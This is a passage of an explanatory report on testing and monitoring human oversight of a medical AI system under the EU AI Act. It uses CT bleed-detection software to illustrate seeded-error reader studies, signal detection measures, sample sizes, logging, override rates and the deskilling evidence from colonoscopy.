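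### What a passed test can hide

Suppose 15 radiologists take part in an ordinary summative test. Each successfully opens several scans, reads the flags, overrides a result and stops the queue order. One unflagged scan contains a bleed, and six radiologists report it as normal. An observer ticking off steps sees each of the six open the scan, look through it and file a report without hesitating. None of the six mentions a problem in the interview, because they do not know they missed the bleed.

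The provider can avoid this by defining success on that task as "reports the bleed" before the test starts. This is consistent with the 2016 guidance, which asks companies to define successful performance for each task and acknowledges that users don't always notice their own errors. But with one bleed per participant, the result is 9 out of 15, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%.

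The FDA states in its guidance that observers record mistakes to find their causes in the design, not to measure how often they happen or compare the result with a numerical pass mark. This approach can reveal a badly placed stop button. But Article 14 requires effective oversight, and nobody can judge effectiveness without some idea of how many errors get through.

### A test with seeded errors

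To estimate how many errors overseers catch, the provider can seed known wrong outputs among correct ones. For the CT software, the test could work like this:

1. Run the version that will go on sale on stored scans whose final diagnosis is known, and pick missed bleeds and false alerts at random from its real mistakes.
2. Mix them with correct results into sets of 200 scans.
3. Recruit 20 radiologists who resemble the future users and had no part in the design.
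4. Tell them what real users will know, including that the software misses about one bleed in ten, but not how many errors are in the set.
5. Have them read the scans on the real screen in a realistic queue, and log each finding, each change of mind and the time taken.
6. Have them read the same scans without the software several weeks earlier or later, with half of them starting each way.
7. Show them the errors they accepted, and ask what they saw and why they decided as they did.

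The reversed order in step 6 matters because people may remember scans or get better with practice.

| | Test set | One month at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 27 | 90 |
| False alerts | 13 | 45 |
| Missed bleeds | 10 | 10 |
| Correct clearances | 150 | 855 |
| Total scans | 200 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged scans that hide a bleed | 1 in 16 | 1 in 87 |

Two thirds of the alerts are correct in both columns, but bleeds the software missed are more than five times as common among the unflagged scans in the test set as in the hospital's real mix. Each radiologist would need 50 hours to encounter ten of these missed bleeds in the real mix, compared with ten hours in the test set. Reading the test set both with and without the software takes the 20 radiologists 400 hours in total.

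### Measuring what overseers catch

Two rates describe most of what happens. The first is the hit rate, H, and the second is the false alarm rate, F:

H = wrong outputs the overseer corrects / all wrong outputs in the test

F = right outputs the overseer rejects / all right outputs in the test

The share of wrong outputs that the overseer follows, 1 − H, measures over-reliance. The share of right outputs that the overseer rejects, F, measures under-reliance.

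The provider should calculate both rates separately for flagged and unflagged scans, because a high combined rate can hide missed diagnoses. For example, a radiologist who corrects 43 of a month's 45 false alerts but finds only two of the ten missed bleeds has corrected 82% of the wrong outputs, while eight patients go undiagnosed.

A high hit rate can also come from rejecting nearly everything. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating how well people distinguish wrong outputs from right ones, called d-prime (d′), from how ready they are to reject an output, called response bias (c):

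d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the overseer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to reject the software's result, and a negative c means the overseer is inclined to reject it. Researchers also call d′ "sensitivity", but it is a different quantity from the software's 90% sensitivity.

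The table shows these measures for three invented radiologists reading unflagged scans. A hit is a bleed that the AI system missed and the radiologist reports, and a false alarm is a report of a bleed on a scan without one.

| Radiologist | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Brown | 90% | 19% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Clark | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.2 |

Brown finds more bleeds than Adams by reporting fainter signs, but is no better at recognising them. In a month with 855 bleed-free scans, Brown would raise about 160 false alarms, compared with about 43 for Adams. Clark is better at recognising bleeds than either of them. A screen that made radiologists like Adams perform like Brown would make them more suspicious, whereas one that made them perform like Clark would make errors easier to see.

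A radiologist who finds all ten bleeds has a hit rate of 100%, so z is infinite. A common correction adds half a hit and one case, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or 95%, and adjusts the false alarms in the same way. With only ten errors per radiologist, individual scores are still rough, so the provider should use them to judge the design and not to rank radiologists.

### How many overseers and how many errors

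For finding design problems, the usual calculation asks how likely it is that at least one participant runs into the problem. If it affects a share p of users, the chance with n participants is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 15 test participants will encounter it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. For a problem that affects one user in 100, the chance is only 14%. Raising the chance to 95% takes 29 participants for the first problem and about 300 for the second.

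The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. It relies partly on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, in which 60 people used one piece of software. Random samples of 15 of them found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. These figures are higher than the 79% calculated for a problem that affects one user in ten, probably because most of the problems in that software affected far more users than that. The FDA cautions that formulas like the one behind the 79% assume everyone is equally likely to meet a problem, which is seldom true.

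Estimating a detection rate takes more data. Suppose 20 radiologists each read ten missed bleeds and find 70% of them, or 140 of 200. If all 200 answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.064, or about 6 points either way

But the answers aren't independent, because a careful radiologist tends to do well on all ten scans and a tired one badly. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike one person's answers are. With m answers from each person, it inflates the variance by a factor called the design effect:

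design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With an ICC of 0.1 and ten scans each, the design effect is 1.9. The 200 answers therefore give only about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 9 points. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices similarly warns that repeated measurements on the same patient make a result look more precise than it is.

| Test | Answers | Margin at 70% detection |
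|---|---|---|
| 15 radiologists, 1 missed bleed each | 15 | ±23 points |
| 20 radiologists, 10 each, independent answers | 200 | ±6 |
| 20 radiologists, 10 each, ICC 0.1 | 200 | ±9 |
| 20 radiologists, 20 each, ICC 0.1 | 400 | ±8 |
| 40 radiologists, 10 each, ICC 0.1 | 400 | ±6 |

Recruiting more people therefore helps more than showing each person more errors. With 20 radiologists and an ICC of 0.1, the margin would stay above 6 points even if each radiologist read thousands of scans with missed bleeds.

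The choice of scans adds uncertainty too. If all 20 radiologists read the same ten missed bleeds, the result depends heavily on whether those ten happened to be easy. If differences between scans account for 20% of the variation in answers, and differences between radiologists for another 10%, the margin of error is about 15 points. Giving the radiologists different selections from a pool of 100 missed bleeds reduces it to about 9. The provider would have to search about 10,000 stored scans to find 100, but a computer can do this without taking up radiologists' time if the final diagnoses are already on file.

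### Radiologist alone, software alone, and both

Radiologists' detection rate with the software means little unless the same radiologists are also tested without it, as in the automation bias experiments. Suppose that, of the bleeds the software misses, they find 70% on their own but only 30% when using the software. They then miss 70% with the software, and 40 of those 70 percentage points come from using it.

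The provider also needs the software's results without a radiologist. In the earlier example, the radiologist and the software each find 90 of 100 bleeds alone, and together they find 93 if the radiologist sees the word "clear" first. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software wants to know how much it improves on the radiologist alone. To measure what the radiologist's oversight adds, the provider has to compare the pair with the software alone. Here, oversight leads to three more bleeds being found, and the radiologist also corrects any false alerts they catch.

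The FDA's draft says that the main evidence for software that helps doctors read images typically comes from reader studies, in which the intended users work with and without the device. It adds that tests of the software by itself may also be useful. A company could pass both kinds of test without examining what happens on the scans that the software gets wrong.

The software-alone figures can also overstate the product's performance. The FDA's draft warns about software that rejects "low-quality" images, since some of them may be difficult cases. In the earlier example of abstention, six of the CT software's ten missed bleeds were in scans where it gave no result. Leaving those scans out raises its apparent sensitivity from 90% (90 of 100) to 96% (90 of 94). The FDA suggests checking the results by assuming the software would have got every excluded case wrong. When testing oversight, the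 provider should include those scans, because a radiologist will have to read them in practice.

### Checklists or experiments

Few providers outside medicine have ever run such a test, and an assessor could instead tick off a list of oversight measures. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe the test and the checklist as two ends of a range in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper without data of its own.

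A checklist might cover whether the overseer has heard about the tendency to over-rely on AI, has had adequate training and has a stop button. These items are quick to check, and companies already know this kind of audit. Langer and colleagues object that a provider could satisfy every item while the oversight fails to reduce risk. A complete list is also hard to write because there is always more detail to add, such as the longest time a person may spend on oversight without a break.

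An experiment shows whether overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. It can also compare two designs. But it needs specialists in research with human participants and takes a lot of time, and its results may not apply well to another workplace. It is also unclear whether the provider has to repeat it after each software update or change of staff. Reaching reliable conclusions about a feature such as explanations often takes several studies.

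Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That trigger would be too weak for the CT software. The checklist result is clear because the stop button works, the training records are complete and each radiologist has signed a statement about automation bias, yet the radiologists may still find only three of the ten bleeds the software missed. The provider's own risk analysis is a better trigger. If the analysis assumes that an overseer will catch a dangerous error, the provider should have evidence that overseers catch it. A checklist is enough for things that are either present or absent, such as logs or a named person with authority to stop the system.

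Cost is a stronger objection for some providers than for others. The 400 hours of reading equal eight months of head CT work at the example hospital, which is a modest expense for a company that sells to 200 hospitals. A small firm selling recruitment software might not be able to afford anything similar. It would also struggle to seed errors, because the experimenters must know which outputs are wrong, and Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that can't all hold at once. The firm can still seed errors that everyone would recognise, such as a score based on another applicant's CV, but catching those is little evidence that recruiters would notice unfair rankings.

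Langer and colleagues warn that without firm standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly if a company justifies it afterwards. The short clause on bias testing in the draft standard that DIN published may not prevent this.

### Who sets the pass mark

Under both FDA documents, the company sets the criteria for success before the test. The draft on AI-enabled devices adds that the criteria should have a clinical justification, for example from published research. In Europe the provider will also set the criteria, and the body that assesses the device can challenge them.

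The earlier example required radiologists to find 90% of the bleeds that the software misses. The readings without software may show that this pass mark is unrealistic. If radiologists working alone find only 70% of these bleeds, because the bleeds are fainter than average, removing all automation bias would not raise that to 90%. The provider then has to improve the software, help radiologists to see faint bleeds, or justify a lower pass mark.

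One alternative is to require that radiologists find at most five percentage points fewer of these bleeds with the software than without it. That is fair to the overseers, but it requires a larger test. Suppose radiologists find equally many bleeds with and without the software, but their two answers differ on a fifth of the scans. With 200 pairs of answers, the margin of error around a difference of zero is about six points, even before allowing for similarities between one person's answers, so the test couldn't rule out a drop of more than five points.

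Any pass mark also has to allow for chance. If the true detection rate is exactly 90%, about half of all tests will give a lower figure. For the provider to have 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, radiologists would have to find about 190 of the 200 missed bleeds, assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.1. A test result of 91% is therefore too low to show with that confidence that the true rate meets a 90% target.

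The pass mark for wrongly rejected outputs, which was one correct alert in 20 for the CT software, should be set with the same care. The assessor should insist that both pass marks be met together, and should insist on seeing the results for each kind of error.

### How a test can mislead

Missed bleeds are more common in the seeded test than in practice, and this alone can inflate the result. Adams, for example, finds 70% of the missed bleeds in the test, with a false alarm rate of 5%. At the hospital such bleeds are much rarer, so Adams becomes more reluctant to report faint signs, and the false alarm rate falls to 1%. Adams can still distinguish scans with bleeds from scans without them equally well (d′ remains 2.2), but the detection rate drops to about 44%. Adams would therefore find four of the ten missed bleeds a month instead of seven.

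This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that rarity changes only a radiologist's readiness to report a bleed. The direction of the change it predicts fits the mammography results described earlier. The provider should therefore report d′ and c along with the detection rate, and treat the detection rate as a best case. It could also have a few radiologists read a set with the hospital's real mix of cases, to see how far their results fall.

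Errors that are too obvious also inflate the result. The provider can avoid this by using real failures of the software, picked at random. A member of staff who chooses "good examples" will probably pick bleeds that are easy to point out.

The participants may also be unusual. Radiologists who volunteer for a study of AI are probably more interested in its weaknesses than their colleagues are, and they know that someone will mark their answers. The FDA warns that participants can be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful, which hides problems. Recruiting everyone on a hospital's rota and paying them for their time would produce a more typical group. Testers cannot remove the effect of being watched, but participants who read scans for several hours are likely to work more as they usually do than those who read only 15.

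Time pressure is easier to reproduce. The FDA asks for test conditions realistic enough to represent actual use, including dim lighting, distractions or multitasking where these matter. For the CT software, one session should include the half-hour rush of 12 scans described earlier, with phone calls from the emergency department. Suppose radiologists find 70% of the bleeds the software missed at a normal pace and 45% in the rush. The provider should base its risk analysis for busy periods on the lower figure, and state in the instructions how many waiting scans one radiologist can safely handle.

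## Checking oversight while the system is in use

A reading test before release shows how 20 radiologists performed over a few hours with one version of the CT software. A year later, the hospital may have installed three updates and hired new radiologists, and the existing radiologists will have seen thousands of correct results from the software. The hospital needs records of what the radiologists do to find out whether they still catch the software's errors.

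### What to record

Software usually logs its own actions. To check oversight, the hospital also needs a record of the radiologist's side.

| Record | Example for one scan | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | Version 3.2, no flag, on screen at 02:14 | Which version was running, and when the radiologist saw its result |
| First finding | "No bleed", entered before the result appeared | What the radiologist would have reported alone |
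| Time spent | Scan open for 48 seconds, 11 others waiting | Whether the radiologist had time to read it |
| Decision | Accepted | Whether the output changed the report |
| Reason for an override | None here; elsewhere, "calcium, not blood" | Whether the software keeps making the same mistake |
| Eventual outcome | Second scan two days later shows a bleed | Whether the decision was right |

Time spent is the easiest of these to misread, because a scan can stay open while the radiologist answers the phone. The outcome is the hardest to obtain because it appears days or weeks later in the patient's record, outside the CT software, and someone has to link the two.

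These records also show how fast a named person works. If managers use them to rank radiologists, the radiologists can leave each scan open longer, and the times will no longer show how long they spend reviewing it. The hospital should report results by team and limit access to individual records.

### What the Act and the draft standards ask for

Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to build automatic logging into high-risk systems. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists three purposes for this logging: detecting risks and significant modifications, helping the provider monitor the product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each match. It sets no minimum for the CT software.

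Article 26 of the European Commission's text sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, which may include little about how staff respond to AI outputs.

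The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is in the same series as the oversight draft that DIN published. It entered its enquiry stage on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". A log could provide such an account without showing whether the radiologist looked at the scan.

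Two other details of the draft are more useful for checking oversight. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. A log that stored only alerts would have 135 entries a month and no record of the 865 unflagged scans, where the missed bleeds are. The draft also requires the provider to plan for logs to last until someone can identify the harm, if that harm is irreversible. The Act's six-month minimum would often be too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not be found for a year or more.

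prEN 18229-1 refers to a draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, for the contents of each log entry. The draft gives a user override as an example of an event to log and treats human oversight as one of three triggers for logging (ISO/IEC, 2025). An entry can include the time, the source, the type of event, its content and its severity. The later diagnosis is not on that list, so the hospital would have to add it. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, so a buyer has good reason to insist on being able to add fields later.

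### Why an override rate is ambiguous

The simplest figure from such a log is the share of outputs that people override. Suppose 55 of the CT software's 1,000 results in a month are wrong, and radiologists override 20 results. Even if every override was right, they corrected only 20 of the 55 errors (36%). The override rate doesn't show how many overrides were right or which errors they corrected, so three departments could have the same rate with very different results.

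| | Department A | Department B | Department C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts dismissed | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| Missed bleeds found | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct alerts dismissed | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong results after review | 35 | 35 | 55 |
| Patients with an undiagnosed bleed | 3 | 10 | 20 |

A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. With H and F as the hit rate and false alarm rate from the pre-release test:

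overrides = H × wrong outputs + F × right outputs

If radiologists correct 60% of the software's 55 errors and reject 1% of its 945 right results, they make about 42 overrides a month. If that number falls to 25, an update may have reduced the software's errors from 55 to 25 while the radiologists stayed as careful as before, correcting 15 errors and rejecting about 10 right results. Or the software may be unchanged and the radiologists may now correct only 28% of its errors, which also gives about 15 corrections and 10 rejections. The hospital can't tell from the override rate alone whether the software has improved or the radiologists are missing more of its errors.

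The hospital can distinguish the two only by checking outcomes, both for the results that people accepted and for those they overrode. In departments A and B, every override was right, so a review of overrides alone would find no errors in either. A computer can compare all unflagged scans with later diagnoses at little cost, although this will miss diagnoses made at other hospitals. Having someone reread a random sample of cleared scans can catch some of the missed cases.

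For some systems, the outcome never becomes known. A company can't learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and an agency that keeps someone in prison because of a high risk score can't learn whether that person would have reoffended. This is one reason the low override rates of public officials are hard to interpret. Managers should avoid setting a target for overrides, because staff can reach it by rejecting correct outputs.

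### Planting errors in live work

Airports test screeners with threat image projection because real bombs in baggage are far too rare to show how well screeners detect them. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener doesn't know which images it has altered. After the screener responds, or fails to respond in time, a message reveals the test.

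This gives the airport a rough detection rate from normal shifts. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) concluded in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that airports need to combine a large amount of data before judging any individual screener. They also recommended using a large library of representative threats and allowing for difficulty, since a gun is easier to recognise from the side than end-on. If the library is small, screeners may memorise the images instead of learning to recognise threats. It is also hard to prove that the method helps screeners find real bombs, because real bombs are so rare.

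The software can fail too. In April 2006, CNN reported that security staff at Atlanta's airport had evacuated the checkpoint area and searched about two hours for a suspicious device that was only a test image. The software had failed to display the message identifying it as a test.

The nearest equivalent for the CT software would be to change its output on a real patient's scan, for example by hiding a correct flag. No hospital should do this, because the patient may lose treatment time, and the harm is greatest when the radiologist fails the test. In baggage screening, the test only holds up a bag for a few seconds while the screener reads a message.

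A safer way is to put an old scan with a known missed bleed into the queue under an invented patient's name. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did something similar when they slipped 100 mammograms into a hospital's screening work. Reading 20 such scans a month would take an hour at three minutes each. If radiologists find 70% of the bleeds, and each answer is independent of the others, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points after one month and 6 after a year.

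A test scan creates risks even when the patient is invented. Real patients behind it wait three minutes longer, so the hospital should pause the tests when the queue is long. The system must also stop a test result from paging the stroke team, entering a real patient's record or distorting the monthly statistics. Radiologists who find a strange-looking bleed at 3 a.m. may wonder whether it is another test, which is dangerous if they hesitate.

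The hospital should tell staff in advance that it plants errors and how it will use the results, but not when the errors will appear. If staff discovered secret tests later, the loss of trust would probably outweigh the benefit of the tests. To protect patients whose old scans it reuses, the hospital also needs a legal basis for using their data and should remove identifying details.

The forced error mode that AESIA recommends avoids most of these problems because it runs only in test environments. In the agency's example from public administration, the system proposes an amount of social aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice the error and enter the right range. If the system did this with a real application, the family could lose money before anyone noticed.

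As in the pre-release test, people in forced-error sessions know they are being tested, so seeded cases in live work give a better measure of what they usually do. The sessions may still improve live work. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods of practice with many targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep reporting targets when they became rare again. The study was done in a laboratory, but a hospital could try ten minutes of practice at the start of a shift.

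For the CT software, forced-error sessions should be the default. Adding invented patients to live work makes sense only if the system can reliably keep them out of treatment and the staff have accepted it.

### Do people lose the skill they need?

Overseers may also get worse at the underlying task, as Bainbridge predicted for factory operators. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight growths in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those in the three months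 after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Because the study was observational, something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study had no data on inspection time. Zhou adds that the two groups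 of patients differed in several ways.

The examinations with AI suggest another reason for caution. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% earlier without it, although that difference could be due to chance. If the AI helped at all, a loss of skill on the days without it can't easily explain why the rate with AI was no higher than before. Patients with fewer adenomas, or less time for each patient, could explain the lower rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favor a different explanation, that exposure to AI lowers unaided performance and so makes AI look better in trials than it is.

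Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after they stopped. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but after adjustment the rates before and after AI use were not clearly different.

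This result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also note that they tested doctors who had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss might therefore fade once people stop using the system. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital whose software crashes while doctors are still using it regularly.

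A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), tested that situation over a longer period, following one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. Pedersen and colleagues object that three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors.

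In an October 2026 review, Sánchez found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one. That is too little evidence to say that AI generally erodes skill, but the possible harm is serious enough for hospitals to check for it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution yet.

### Practising without the system

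Switching the software off now and then lets radiologists practise without it, but they would miss more bleeds on those days. In the earlier example, radiologists who read each scan before seeing the software's result find seven more bleeds a month than they would without the software, so switching it off for one day in 20 would leave about four more patients a year undiagnosed. Radiologists can avoid these missed diagnoses by practising on stored scans instead.

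To notice a loss, the hospital also needs to know how well its radiologists read scans before it installed the software, and it can't measure this afterwards. Ideally, it should give them a set of stored scans to read before installation and a similar set each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 84%, it would need about 490 scans with bleeds in each round, even if all the answers were independent. With ten radiologists, that is 49 scans with bleeds each, plus enough normal scans to make the test realistic. A small hospital could share the test with others.

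The hospital should also rehearse a software failure. For one shift in a simulated queue, the software stops, the scans return to their usual order and the staff manage every scan themselves. This tests whether enough people are on duty as well as whether they can read the scans without the software.

### When to test again

The hospital and the provider should agree in advance which changes require which checks, because repeating the full 400-hour test after every update or staff change would be excessive.

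| Trigger | Sign in the records | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | New version number | Reading test with errors from the new version |
| New population | Different ages, scanners or share of scans with bleeds | Software's accuracy on local scans, then the reading test if its errors have changed |
| Changed staffing | More scans per radiologist, or more juniors at night | The busy half-hour of the test, with the new rota |
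| Rise in very fast acceptances | More unflagged scans closed within 30 seconds | Forced-error session with the same team |

AESIA advises paying particular attention to training and evaluation whenever a new version changes the data or the model. DIN's contents list for the oversight draft includes a heading on reviewing oversight assignments, which suggests that a provider following the draft couldn't treat its original staffing plan as permanent.

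For fast acceptances, the hospital needs a threshold that chance will seldom cross. Suppose radiologists normally close 2% of unflagged scans within 30 seconds, or about 17 a month. If these occur independently, well under 1% of months would have 30 or more by chance, so 30 is a reasonable threshold. A count that high may still have a harmless cause, such as a new viewer that loads images before the clock starts.

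Rereading those 30 scans would take an hour and a half and reveal little about how carefully the radiologists had read them. The system usually misses one bleed in every 87 scans it doesn't flag, so the 30 would probably contain none. A forced-error session gives a clearer answer because it includes enough bleeds to test whether the radiologists catch them.

Some changes will not set off any trigger, and a single hospital will be slow to notice them from outcomes alone. If radiologists went from finding 70% of the missed bleeds to finding 50%, the hospital would need about 90 such bleeds from before the change and 90 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the drop. At ten a month, that would take nine months of scans after the change. A provider with data from 200 similar hospitals would need less than two days of scans, plus the wait for the diagnoses. Article 26 already requires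 deployers to pass relevant monitoring information to the provider, and the purchase contract should state that this includes what the radiologists decided and what the patients turned out to have.
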